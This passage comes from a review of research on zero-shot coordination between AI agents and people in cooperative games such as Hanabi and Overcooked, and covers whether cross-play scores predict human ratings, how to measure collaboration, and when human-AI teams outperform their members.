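With no labels to go by, the players can only choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can be sure of matching again if both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever. If they miss, they have to choose at random again. Either plan earns 0.5 points on average, because a random round averages zero and half the time the players are sure of a point in the second round.

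When a player who repeats is paired with one who switches, they average −0.5, because whenever they match in the first round, they always miss in the second. If training produces the two plans equally often, agents from separate runs average 0, no better than pulling levers at random. In the experiments, some runs of other-play learned one plan and others learned the other. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such ties, rather than imperfect training, may account for the gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play that Hu and colleagues found when they added other-play alone to their Hanabi agents.

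#### Breaking the tie

The fix is to give all the designers the same rule for choosing among tied policies. The rule might rank players higher if their choices are more consistent from one round to the next, which would favor repeating. But it has to work in every game and give the same ranking whatever the labels are.

Treutlein and colleagues build such a rule from a neural network with random weights. They first rewrite each record of play so that the labels no longer matter, for example by calling the first action 0 and the next new one 1. The network turns each rewritten record into a number, and a policy's rank is the average of these numbers. Every designer uses the same random network, trains several policies with other-play and keeps the one with the highest rank. When designers could choose among as many as 32 policies, their agents scored close to the theoretical maximum with one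 another. They also prove that an exact version of this method is the best solution to the label-free problem.

That success led Treutlein and colleagues to reject the formal problem. A network with random weights is as arbitrary as a private code in Hanabi, and a stranger can't guess its outputs. If the best solution relies on an agreement like this, the problem still allows the arbitrary conventions it was meant to rule out.

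A second game shows that a better rule for breaking ties wouldn't always help. It resembles the first, but one player has an extra task in a third round, which makes the two players distinguishable. If they choose different levers in the first round, other-play has one player switch and the other repeat their choice. The extra task gives no sensible reason for either player in particular to switch, so a stranger might expect the other one to do it. Treutlein and colleagues would rather have both players choose at random again, as people who had never met might do. No optimal solution to the label-free problem can include that behaviour, because when everyone follows the same method, choosing at random earns fewer points than having one player switch.

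Treutlein and colleagues propose a replacement in which designers can agree on the general idea of a training method but not on specifics such as labels, random seeds, settings or code. Each designer writes a separate program and trains an agent on a game drawn at random from a range of games. The researchers admit that the line between a general idea and a detail is vague, so the new version has no straightforward mathematical definition.

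#### Varying the code

The August 2026 test by Wolski and colleagues is a first attempt to apply this revised definition. They wrote 22 versions of other-play for the game Yokai and trained eight agents with each. The versions differed in details such as the type of network, how the learning rate changed and how heavily the agent discounted later rewards. The researchers dropped half of the versions because their agents played poorly even with their own training partners.

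The other 11 averaged 4.89 points within a version and 4.85 across versions, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals (4.61 to 5.17 and 4.75 to 4.94). Dropping the weak versions seems fair, because any designer could notice and fix poor self-play before their agent plays with anyone else. Wolski and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for other games and methods, including off-belief learning.

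We can also learn little about people from this result. The same team wrote all the versions, so independent designers had no chance to interpret the idea differently. A person also differs more from any of these programs than the programs differ from one another. To apply the result to people, we would have to assume that a person's way of thinking is in effect another version of other-play, which the experiment doesn't test.

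The Trento games give some idea of what people do share. Faillo and colleagues compared k-level reasoning with *team reasoning*, in which each player asks what would be best for the pair and then does their part. Team reasoning is closer to other-play and leads to the €9 circle, but most students chose a €10 circle, as k-level reasoning predicts. In another game, two circles paid €11 to one player and €9 to the other, while the third paid €10 to both. There, 88.9% chose the third circle, which fits team reasoning but not k-level reasoning.

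Faillo and colleagues conclude that no single theory is likely to explain how people coordinate. The same students used something like one method in one game and the other in the next, and the researchers found little sign that the students fell into distinct types. Large majorities made the same kind of choice within each of these two games, which partly supports the idea that people approach a problem in a common way. But their approach changed with the payoffs, so a designer can't simply replace it with one fixed algorithm.

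### The same game

The strict problem also assumes that the game is *common knowledge*. Both sides know the rules and rewards, know that the other side knows them, know that the other side knows this, and so on. For agents that learn by trial and error, this amounts to training on identical simulators.

Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, accept the assumption for Hanabi and Overcooked but argue that it fails for most real tasks. They imagine robots from several manufacturers working in an earthquake zone that nobody could have fully specified in advance. The robots have different sensors and may interpret the scene differently.

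Even in Overcooked, a person may not fit the assumption that both players have the same rewards. Both cooks follow the same rules, but someone who would rather make tomato soup is in effect playing for different rewards, and the agent may not know it.

In the noisy version of the problem, each agent sees its own distorted copy of the game. In one example, the rewards of three levers vary from round to round around an average of 5, and each agent sees them with random errors. The agents earn a lever's true reward if they both pull it and lose 2 points if they pull different levers. An agent that trusts its own view completely may pull a lever that looks poor to its partner.

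Anwar and colleagues turn this into an ordinary zero-shot problem by treating the true game as a hidden fact about the world. Each agent's distorted copy of the game is then a private clue to the true one, as a hint in Hanabi is a clue to a hidden card. Existing methods such as other-play can train agents on this larger problem. The agents still need to share knowledge of which games are possible and how large the errors tend to be.

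The researchers trained one group of agents with fixed, known levels of error and another with levels that varied from game to game. In a 16-round version of the lever game, agents could watch each other's choices. When an agent from the first group had a clear view of the rewards and its partner had a poor one, the pair did only as well as if both had the poor view. Agents from the second group made use of the better view. When one had a perfect view and the other a very distorted one, they scored about as well as two agents that both saw the true rewards. This advantage largely disappeared in the one-round game, where an agent can't learn from its partner's behaviour.

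Some of the remaining assumptions mattered less than expected. The second group still coordinated well when they knew each other's level of error only roughly. In the 16-round game, training on a uniform distribution of possible games worked about as well as training on the true distribution.

The most worrying result for work with people is that pairs in which only one agent had trained with varying errors did little better than pairs in which neither had. The training seems to help mainly when both partners have had it, and a designer can't retrain the human partner. People may already be good at handling a partner who sees things differently, since everyday life gives them plenty of practice, but Anwar and colleagues ran no trials with people.

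### General principles or a model of people?

Defenders of the strict problem can accept much of this. Treutlein and colleagues say they are looking for general principles behind a humanlike way of learning. On this view, the shared algorithm isn't meant to describe a particular person. Researchers leave out labels to find out how much coordination the structure of a game allows on its own. Designers can add focal points and local conventions later.

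The reply is reasonable as a research plan, and the good results of off-belief learning with human proxies show that it can produce useful agents. But if the principles are supposed to be humanlike, whether people follow them is an empirical question. Hu and colleagues asked whether human strategies in Hanabi have "an OP-like quality", where OP stands for other-play, and answered by measuring how well people scored with their bot. A good score is weak evidence of this, because people can do well with a partner who is easy to understand even if they would never have chosen the same moves.

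Watching people play with each other would give more direct evidence. Researchers could record what each training method recommends for cooperative games that nobody has played, then have pairs of people play them twice, once with the labels shuffled separately for each player and once with ordinary labels that both can see.

The shuffled games would be a fairer test of the strict problem than the Trento experiment, in which partners saw the circles in the same places. Students who avoided the odd circle did lean slightly towards certain positions, though too weakly to help them much. Faillo and colleagues considered shuffling the positions but decided against it, because each player would then have only two real options, choosing the €9 circle or gambling that both players would land on the same €10 circle. Both of their theories make the same prediction for games of this type. When a game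 openly offers two options, people almost always choose the better one. They might therefore agree with other-play once they understood that no labels were available, though they would first have to see that the three circles had become two choices.

If people then chose what a method recommends across many different games, its defenders could fairly call the method's principle humanlike. The games with ordinary labels would show how much an agent loses by relying on that principle alone. If most people went back to the lever marked "1", the agent would also need to know about the label.

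## Do scores between agents predict results with people?

Even if people don't reason as the strict problem assumes, agents that do well on it could still be good partners for them. Cross-play scores might predict how many points an agent earns with people, whether people like playing with it, or only which of two training methods will do better. They could predict one of these without predicting the others. For example, if every agent earned five points fewer with people than with other agents, cross-play scores would be too high but would still rank the agents correctly. Two agents can also earn the same score while people strongly prefer one of them.

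### Two Hanabi partners and 29 people

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play with two agents. One was trained using other-play with the auxiliary task, the combination that Hu and colleagues had tried with 20 board-game players. The other, SmartBot, is a hand-written program that follows common human conventions. The researchers expected people to score higher with the other-play agent and to prefer it, because its developers had designed its training for unfamiliar partners.

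After a practice game, each person played three games with each of the two agents without knowing which was which. The study aimed to collect both opinions and scores, so people rated the agent after every game and compared the two at the end.

The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709). With so few people, this doesn't prove that the agents were equally good partners, but it gives no sign that either was much better. People's opinions favored SmartBot far more clearly. They preferred it, trusted it more, understood it better and thought it played better. Only the question about mental workload had no clear result, and some people found the other-play agent undemanding because they had given up on working with it.

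Three people scored 24 with the other-play agent, one point short of perfect, and all three preferred SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed. One of them scored 70 points over three games with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot.

The dislike came mainly from the 19 people who considered themselves experienced, while the 10 others rated the two agents about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which doesn't help much when their partner's moves make no sense to them. They also note that human players often agree on conventions before a game and discuss the game afterwards, whereas other-play prepares an agent for a partner with the same kind of training.

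### Eight agents and 241 people

A larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), tested whether measurements made without people could predict such opinions. The researchers first had a wide range of Hanabi agents play 125 games in every pairing, then chose eight agents for games with people. The table gives the average scores between agents.

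| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play within one method | Cross-play between methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 21.27 | 21.17 | 12.54 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.43 | 23.30 | 14.82 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.17 | 23.93 | 13.54 |
| Other-play with auxiliary task | 23.90 | 23.00 | 16.40 |
| Any-Play with auxiliary task | 23.13 | 22.00 | 16.13 |
| SmartBot | 23.29 | – | 10.39 |
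| HolmesBot | 20.68 | – | 6.20 |
| Random bot | 1.18 | – | 1.64 |

Any-Play rewards variety during training, somewhat like fictitious co-play. HolmesBot is another hand-written program. The last three agents have no within-method score because they have no separate training runs to compare.

Each of the 241 participants played four games with each of two agents, and the first game with each agent was practice. Participants earned a dollar for every point of their average score. After each set of four games, they answered questions about teamwork, trust, predictability and how well they and the agent understood each other. The researchers added six of the answers to get a *teamwork rating*, on a scale they give as 0 to 35.

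The off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, which showed that people can like a learning agent at least as much as a hand-written one. Other-play and Any-Play received low ratings. SmartBot did about as well as other-play, although people had clearly preferred SmartBot in 2021. The mix of players may explain the difference. Only 93 of the 241 people rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more out of 7, and less experienced players in the earlier study had also rated the two agents alike.

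The next table shows how strongly several measures correlated with the teamwork rating. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means there is none.

| Measure | With the random bot | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Score with people | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Cross-play within one method | – | 0.23 |
| Cross-play between methods | 0.37 | 0.05 |
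| How often the agent discards a card it knows it could play | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| How often the agent plays a card it knows will succeed | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Variety of the agent's actions | −0.09 | 0.30 |

The random bot scores almost nothing with anyone and people dislike it, so including it makes many measures look informative even if they can't distinguish between competent partners. With the bot excluded, cross-play between methods had no significant relationship with the rating (p = 0.34).

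Siu and colleagues conclude that an agent's average score with other agents predicts its rating better than its score with people does. Their table supports this only weakly. The self-play score predicts ratings better than the score with people only when the random bot is included. The figure of 0.23 for cross-play within one method covers the five learning agents, while the 0.20 for the score with people covers seven agents, so the two aren't directly comparable. The score with people also comes from a handful of games per person, which makes it much noisier than an average over hundreds of games between agents.

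The low correlations don't necessarily mean that cross-play is bad at ranking agents, either. People rate the same agent differently, and a single score per agent can't account for those differences. Even a measure that ranked all the agents correctly would therefore correlate imperfectly with individual ratings.

The study's main limitation is its small number of agents. It collected 482 ratings, enough to learn what these participants thought of each agent, but a test of cross-play needs many agents with different cross-play scores. Suppose the average ratings of eight agents had a correlation of 0.5 with their cross-play scores. The usual 95% interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.9, so the true relationship could be strong, absent or slightly negative. With 40 agents, it would run from about 0.2 to 0.7. The very small p-values for most of the correlations are calculated as if each rating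 were separate evidence, so they greatly overstate the strength of the evidence about agents outside the study. The problem is worse for cross-play within one method, since three of the five agents came from off-belief learning.

### Why people got on better with off-belief agents

People also scored more points with the off-belief agents than with other-play or Any-Play agents, although those two scored highest when paired with agents trained by other methods. In the Hanabi challenge, off-belief learning did far better with human proxies than other-play did.

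The choice of test partners may partly explain this. Several agents in the pool were built on SAD, the algorithm that the other-play agent also uses, and the habits they shared with it may have raised its score. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that another pool could have produced a stronger or weaker correlation with people's ratings.

People also read intentions into hints. Fukushima and colleagues examined 2,040 older Hanabi games in which 228 people played with one of three hand-written agents, drawn at random for each game. Two of the agents, Full and Intentional, choose a hint by predicting how the person will respond. The third, Outer, tries to give informative hints.

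| | Full | Intentional | Outer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted cards that were playable | 57.4% | 59.3% | 43.5% |
| Possible cards ruled out by a hint, across the whole hand | 36.5% | 36.2% | 39.0% |
| Failures when the person played a card straight after a hint | 7.6% | 8.3% | 30.8% |

Outer's hints gave slightly more literal information about the hand, but people often seem to have taken them as advice to play a card. A partner that plays only cards it is certain of would never make this mistake, so tests with such partners could miss the problem. A few people supplied most of the data, though the difference between Outer and the others also appeared when the researchers compared games by the same person.

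Off-belief learning may suit people because it starts from the literal meaning of hints and adds further meanings in a fairly natural order. When Fukushima and colleagues ran five levels of these agents in self-play, level-1 agents failed on 6.3% of their plays, close to the 7.8% predicted from literal information. Level-5 agents took much bigger risks, with a predicted failure rate of 24.1%, but failed only 2.4% of the time. By this measure, the higher levels come close to human pairs, though the agents may infer different things from the hints than people do.

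Moves that look irrational also seem to matter. In the 2025 study, people could press a button to flag their partner's last move as questionable. In 43% of the plays they flagged, the agent knew the card would fail, and in 13% of the flagged discards, it knew the card was playable.

In games between agents, other-play and Any-Play played cards they knew would fail on 1.2% of turns, compared with 0.8% to 1.0% for the off-belief agents. Some of these moves might pay off later, but a person sees an obvious mistake and may stop trusting the partner. The difference is small, so it probably explains only part of the gap in ratings. Siu and colleagues also estimate that an agent's teamwork rating falls by about 9 points for each extra percentage point of turns on which it discards a card it knows is playable. That estimate goes beyond their data, because no agent except the random bot discarded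 such cards on more than about 0.5% of turns.

### Comparing whole methods

Researchers who propose a new method usually care more about whether it beats the alternatives than about predicting exact scores. A few Overcooked papers have tested the same methods with other agents, human proxies and people.

You, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents on 6,000 randomly generated kitchens. Their method saves earlier versions of the agent as partners and trains more often on the combinations of kitchen and partner where the agent has scored worst. They compared it with three other ways of choosing training kitchens, testing the agents in five new kitchens of increasing difficulty. The new method came first in all five in cross-play and with a human proxy. Cross-play correctly predicted which method would do best with 20 people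 in four of the kitchens, but not in the hardest one, where the new method lost its lead and people's preferences among the four agents were also mixed.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* compares more methods and shows a less tidy pattern. Its own method creates varied partners by penalising them for getting close to a chosen situation, such as standing in a particular part of the kitchen. The partners train with the reward

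R̃ = R − α × Σ 1 / (d(s, s̃) + ε)

Here R is the game's ordinary reward, s is the current situation and s̃ is one of the situations to avoid. The distance between them is d, α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A partner that must avoid the shortest route learns another way to make soup. The method gradually stops choosing situations that the task requires, such as picking up a plate. The final agent trains partly with copies of itself and partly with these partners, but it is always trained on the ordinary reward and isn't told what its partner is avoiding. Without the penalised partners, its average cross-play score in the five standard kitchens fell from 278.6 to 126.4.

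Forty people then played one-minute games with agents from seven methods. State blocking had the best scores with both people and human proxies in every kitchen. For six of the methods, the paper gives the average number of deliveries per game with people, which gives a rough ranking to compare with cross-play results.

| Method | Average cross-play score | Deliveries per game with people |
|---|---|---|
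| State blocking | 278.6 | 2.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | 223.8 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 153.8 | 1.2 |
| GAMMA (partners drawn from a model of other agents' play) | 153.4 | 1.4 |
| E3T (self-play with a partly random partner) | 126.4 | 2.6 |
| MEP (a population rewarded for unpredictability) | 107.6 | 2.1 |

Below first place, the cross-play ranking and the ranking with people have little in common. E3T and MEP had the lowest cross-play scores but came second and third with people, while fictitious co-play dropped from second place to a tie for fourth with GAMMA. Some of this mismatch comes from Asymmetric Advantages, a kitchen where self-play agents score about 500 with almost any partner from their own method. Without that kitchen in the cross-play average, self-play falls to last place, which is also its rank with people. But E3T is still fifth in cross-play and second with people.

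Jha and colleagues had also found that people scored well with E3T, so this result may not be due to chance. An agent that has practised with a partly random partner may be better prepared for human mistakes than for another agent's fixed routine. People can also learn an agent's habits and work around them, and most trained agents are much worse at this.

In both papers, the researchers' own new method came first, so identifying the best method is a fairly easy test for cross-play. The state-blocking researchers also used cross-play scores to choose their method's settings for each kitchen, which helped it win the cross-play comparison. The results suggest that cross-play can detect a large improvement, but they give little reason to trust its ranking of the other methods.

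### Partners with human limits

In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, published in October 2026, Simmons, De Ath and Everson set out to test cross-play's predictions directly. They use a version of Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft between two flags. One player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land alone. The game runs at 50 frames per second, so reaction time matters.

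The researchers trained simulated partners that pursue the game's normal reward but have some of the limits of a human body:

- They see the game with an average delay of 80 to 110 milliseconds, and their key presses take effect another 60 to 80 milliseconds later.
- After acting, they have to wait an average of 120 to 150 milliseconds before they can act again, and they must hold each input for at least 80 milliseconds.
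- They don't notice small changes in speed or tilt. The change they need is larger when the craft is already moving fast or tilting steeply, as it is for people.

Each partner has its own eyesight and its own delays, which vary from moment to moment. This makes the partners varied without recordings of people or rewards for being different.

Simmons et al. tested whether the partners with human limits behaved more like people than agents without limits did. They had 20 colleagues and acquaintances play alone, then compared them with the simulated players on 22 features of play. The limited partners were closer to people overall. For example, people pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times per second, the limited partners 1.62 times and the unlimited agents 6.12 times. The limited partners still differed considerably from people, who took 286 milliseconds on average to correct a tilt, compared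 with 131 milliseconds for the limited partners.

The researchers then trained agents to control the main engine with these partners and compared them with agents trained in three other ways. Each agent played with new partners of all four kinds. The table shows average rewards.

| How the agent trained | With partners of the same kind | With the other three kinds | With all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
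| With partners that have human limits | 203.4 | 266.6 | 250.8 |
| Population-based training | 277.9 | 242.9 | 251.7 |
| Fictitious co-play | 280.1 | 232.6 | 244.4 |
| Together with one learning partner | 242.7 | 222.7 | 227.7 |

When paired with the same partners, the new agents did about as well as those from population-based training and fictitious co-play, and better than those that had trained with one learning partner. They were the only agents to score higher with unfamiliar kinds of partner than with the kind they had trained with, but that is because they had trained with partners with human limits, which were the hardest for every agent.

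Simmons and colleagues plan to find out whether this order holds with 100 people. Each person will play 20 short games alone, 20 with an agent from each method and then another 20 alone. There will be ten separately trained agents per method, and each of them will play with ten people. The researchers will analyse the scores with the model

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + βⱼ + uᵢ + vⱼₖ + εᵢⱼ

where yᵢⱼ is person i's average score with method j. The expected score with the new method is β₀, and βⱼ is how much another method adds or subtracts. The next two terms separate out the skill of the person, uᵢ, and how far the particular agent k differs from others trained the same way, vⱼₖ. The last term, εᵢⱼ, is whatever remains. Most earlier trials can't separate a good method from a lucky training run in this way.

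The October paper describes the study as forthcoming, and no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The study will be a limited test of whether cross-play ranks methods correctly, because three of the four methods have almost the same cross-play score, so the scores predict only that the fourth will do worse with people. It could be more informative if the researchers compare cross-play scores with human results for each of the 40 agents, five times as many as in the 2025 Hanabi study.

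### What would settle the question

A high cross-play score, whether within one method or between methods, doesn't guarantee good results with people. The self-play bot in the earlier trial by Hu and colleagues had high cross-play within its method but didn't do well with people. In 2025, people did better with off-belief agents than with the two agents that scored highest between methods.

It is harder to say whether high cross-play is necessary for doing well with people, because the trials by Hu and Siu and their colleagues hardly tested this. All the learning agents in those three trials scored above 20 in cross-play within their own method. In Overcooked, self-play agents had low cross-play scores in the harder kitchens and did badly with people, as we would expect if high cross-play were necessary. But E3T counts against a strict version of that claim, because it came second with people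 across the five kitchens even though its agents from separate runs averaged 38 points in Counter Circuit, less than two soups per game. On current evidence, a low cross-play score is a reason to look for private habits, but not enough to rule a method out.

To settle the question, researchers would need many more agents, not just more people. A good study might use at least 40 agents from a dozen methods, with several training runs of each, and include some agents with very low cross-play scores. It should also include hand-written programs and agents trained on human data, since these are the most likely exceptions. The researchers would publish the cross-play scores and the exact pool of test partners before anyone played. They would then record people's scores and preferences separately and count each agent, rather than each rating, as one piece of evidence. They would also need at least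 two games, because agents in Hanabi and Overcooked tend to fail for different reasons.

Testing the same agents with human proxies would show which of the two tests better predicts results with people. If agents with low cross-play scores regularly did well with people, researchers should stop using cross-play to discard methods. If almost none did, cross-play would be a useful first filter, though many agents that passed might still work poorly with people.

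## Does a high team score show collaboration?

Methods for strict zero-shot coordination, learning from human data and training with simulated partners all try to raise the team's reward, and researchers mostly compare the resulting agents by that reward. But in Overcooked, both cooks earn the reward for a soup, whoever made it. An agent that fills the pots, fetches the plates and serves the soup while the person wanders around can score as well as one that shares the work. The team can also score well if the person does everything and the agent doesn't help.

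To tell these cases apart, *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) counts how often one player's action makes another player's action possible.

### Counting when one cook relies on the other

The measure uses STRIPS, a notation for planning problems that dates from 1971. STRIPS describes a situation as a list of true facts, such as "the counter is empty", and describes each action a by three further lists:

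- pre(a), the preconditions, which must be true before a player can take the action.
- add(a), the facts that the action makes true.
- del(a), the facts that it makes false.

Suppose player j takes action aⱼ, and player i later takes action aᵢ. The two actions form an *interdependence* if

add(aⱼ) ⊆ pre(aᵢ), with i ≠ j

The earlier action made something true that the later action needed. The interdependence is *constructive* if the object involved also ends up in something the team was trying to produce and does not go in a circle between the players.

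An onion in the Counter Circuit kitchen shows how this works:

1. Cook A puts an onion on the empty counter in the middle of the kitchen. This adds the fact "onion on counter" and deletes "counter empty".
2. Cook B picks the onion up from the other side. The precondition for this is "onion on counter", which A made true, so the two actions form an interdependence.
3. B puts the onion in a pot, and the team later serves the soup. The onion has therefore contributed to the goal.
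4. A never gets the onion back, and B had not held it before. The pair of actions counts as one constructive interdependence.

The exchange would not count if B had put the onion back and A had picked it up again, or if B were still carrying the onion when the game ended. So in Overcooked, a constructive interdependence is in practice a useful hand-over.

The definition can also cover help that doesn't involve handing anything over. In an extended version of the paper, Biswas and colleagues describe a rescue from a burning house. A nurse needs 100 timesteps to treat a victim in a room that is on fire, but only 20 once a firefighter has put the fire out. Putting out the fire counts as help, even though the nurse could have treated the victim without it.

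### What happened in the kitchens

The researchers tested four agents trained with simulated partners: COLE, fictitious co-play, the hidden-preference agent of Yu and colleagues, and MEP, which trains with a population rewarded for unpredictability. They used two kitchens, Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make soup alone, and Counter Circuit, where either can, but passing onions across the counter saves walking around it.

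Each agent played in both kitchens with a copy of itself, a human proxy and people. In Counter Circuit, it also played with a scripted partner. The proxies came from an existing test kit, ZSC-Eval. The researchers recruited 36 students, five for a pilot and 31 for the main study, who played 16 one-minute rounds each. The table shows the averages for rounds with people.

| Agent | Reward, Counter Circuit | Hand-overs | Reward, Forced Coordination | Hand-overs |
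|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.21 | 1.89 | 56.87 | 11.37 |
| MEP | 50.00 | 0.92 | 44.10 | 8.69 |
| Hidden preferences | 41.11 | 1.38 | 60.55 | 12.05 |
| Fictitious co-play | 22.55 | 0.97 | 35.34 | 7.06 |

In Counter Circuit, reward and hand-overs were weakly correlated (r = 0.19). At the usual 20 points per soup, teams with COLE served nearly four soups but made about one useful hand-over for every two soups. Teams with fictitious co-play served far fewer soups but made more hand-overs per soup.

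Games without people show the same thing more sharply. When paired with copies of themselves in Counter Circuit, COLE and the hidden-preference agent both earned 120 points, but COLE made 10.23 hand-overs and the other agent 1.82. With the human proxy, COLE earned 100 points with 7.52 hand-overs, and the hidden-preference agent earned 160 with 4.5. (MEP's hand-over figures are identical in self-play and with the proxy, in both kitchens, although its rewards differ. This looks like a copying error, so it seems best to ignore them.)

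The scripted partner kept putting onions on the counter for the agent to cook. Fictitious co-play and the hidden-preference agent accepted none of them and scored zero, so the score alone would have shown that they failed to collaborate. COLE and MEP ignored 89% and 76% of the partner's offers, respectively, but still averaged about two soups a game, so their failure to collaborate would not have been clear from the score.

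### Kitchens where nobody has to cooperate

One could object that the agents in Counter Circuit have done nothing wrong. A cook who can make soup alone may be sensible to do so, especially when working with a stranger. Biswas and colleagues note that the passing strategy is more efficient but fails if the partner doesn't join in. An agent that avoids depending on an unknown partner makes much the same choice as a player who pulls the 0.9 lever.

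Biswas and colleagues answer part of this objection by including Forced Coordination, where reward and hand-overs were strongly correlated (r = 0.81). They conclude that the score is a reliable guide to cooperation where the task requires it. But the kitchen's layout almost guarantees this correlation, because counting hand-overs there is nearly the same as counting soups. The table shows about one hand-over for every five points, or four per soup, which is what we would expect if three onions and a plate have to cross the counter each time.

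The scripted partner provides better evidence, because it plainly tried to cooperate and the agents mostly failed to respond. In Counter Circuit, the agents also failed to take up between 70% and 98% of people's offers. Some of these may not have been offers, since the researchers count any onion left on the counter as one, and a person may have just wanted free hands to fetch a plate. Even in Forced Coordination, where a cook who can't reach the onions can get them only through these offers, between 37% and 41% of the offers weren't taken up. Part of the Counter Circuit figure must therefore reflect surplus onions and games that ended before an onion could be taken.

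None of the tests paired two people, so we don't know how many hand-overs would be normal in Counter Circuit. If pairs of people also made one or two a minute, the agents' low numbers wouldn't be a concern. The count also leaves out cooperation without hand-overs, such as stepping out of a partner's way or taking the pot that the partner isn't using. The study gives good evidence that a high score doesn't require hand-overs and that these agents often miss a clear invitation, but weaker evidence that the teams weren't cooperating.

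Biswas and colleagues also tried adding hand-overs to the training reward:

modified reward = task reward + α × number of constructive interdependencies, with α = 0.3

Over five million timesteps, agents trained with fictitious co-play, MEP and the hidden-preference method all learned to make more hand-overs, while their task reward stayed about the same. If the extra hand-overs don't produce more soup, it isn't clear what the team gains from them, unless people prefer such a partner. The researchers present the experiment as preliminary and show only training curves.

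### Asking people about their partners

People in the same study thought the agents did cooperate. After each round, they rated several statements from 1 to 5. In Counter Circuit, their average rating was 3.33 for the statement that their partner had responded to their attempts to work together, and 3.31 for the statement that it had tried to work with them. Both are modestly but significantly above the neutral 3. Biswas and colleagues take this as a reason not to rely on questionnaires alone. It could equally show that counting hand-overs isn't enough, because people may have noticed forms of help that the count leaves out.

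Researchers tend to write their own questions when they ask people to rate an agent, so the answers are difficult to compare across studies. Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate five statements, for example that the agent was consistent or that its behaviour was frustrating. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* used a single statement about coordinating well as a team.

Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, offer two standard questionnaires, both answered on a scale from 1 to 6:

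- The *Perceived Cooperativity Scale* has 14 statements about the partner, for instance that it made clear what it wanted to achieve. They come from a theory of joint activity that lists what makes a good partner, such as being predictable and accepting guidance.
- The *Teaming Perception Scale* has nine statements, three each about the team as a whole, the person's own contribution and the partner's contribution.

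The researchers tested the scales with 409 people in three studies. In the first, 94 students played Hanabi. In the second, 182 people checked facts with four versions of a chatbot, some designed to be unhelpful. In the third, 133 drivers rated Tesla's trip planner, using only the first scale because a trip planner isn't really a teammate.

Attig and colleagues checked whether the statements within each scale measured the same thing, whether its scores agreed with established measures of related qualities, and whether those scores distinguished good partners from bad ones. The first scale did well on all three. Its statements were highly consistent (average reliability of 0.93, where 1 is perfect), and its scores rose with ratings of the partner's competence (average correlation of 0.74). The researchers had dropped a fifteenth statement that people found hard to answer.

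The Hanabi players had two games each with another person, with a rule-based program called Piers and with a learning agent. Their average ratings were:

| Rating | Person | Rule-based program | Learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming: the team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Teaming: the partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Teaming: one's own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

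The gap between the two machines is much larger than the gap between the program and a person. That shouldn't count against learning agents in general, because this one was a version of Rainbow that had trained with only one partner, Piers, and people liked the off-belief agents that Siu and colleagues tested.

The last row gives a reason to be cautious about self-reports. People thought they had contributed about equally whoever their partner was, and their answers to the three statements behind this row were barely consistent with one another in the Hanabi games. Attig and colleagues suspect that people like to see themselves as cooperative, or that Hanabi gives them no chance to be uncooperative.

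### The case for keeping the score

One argument for the team score is that it is objective and comparable, while ratings depend on what people expect. Anybody can recompute a score from the record of a game. Before filling in the questionnaires, however, the Hanabi players learned whether their partner had been a person or a machine. That knowledge may explain some of the higher ratings they gave to people. It can't explain why they rated one machine so far above another, but it makes the comparison with people less certain. Ratings also depend on players' experience. For example, experienced Hanabi players disliked the other-play agent.

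The reply is right about ratings, and Attig and colleagues have yet to test whether their ratings correlate with better play. But scores are comparable only when studies use the same rules, and Hanabi studies don't always do so. Counts of hand-overs are as objective as counts of soups, because both come from the game record. Ratings are also the natural way to measure whether people would want to work with the agent again, which matters if they are free to switch it off.

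Even if only the score matters, it has to be compared with something. Studies usually compare the scores of teams with different agents. This shows which agent is better, but not whether the person and the agent gained anything by working together.

### Does the team beat its better member?

Research on people who use AI for other tasks has a stricter standard. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish *augmentation*, where the team does better than the person alone, from *synergy*, where it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, using the measure

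g = (team's average − comparison's average) / standard deviation

with a small correction for sample size. Compared with people alone, the teams did better (g = 0.64). Compared with whichever member was better alone, they did worse (g = −0.23). On average, it would have been better to let the stronger member do the task.

The result depended on who the stronger member was. When people were better alone, the teams showed synergy (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, they lost ground (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this:

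| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In nearly all the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it don't.

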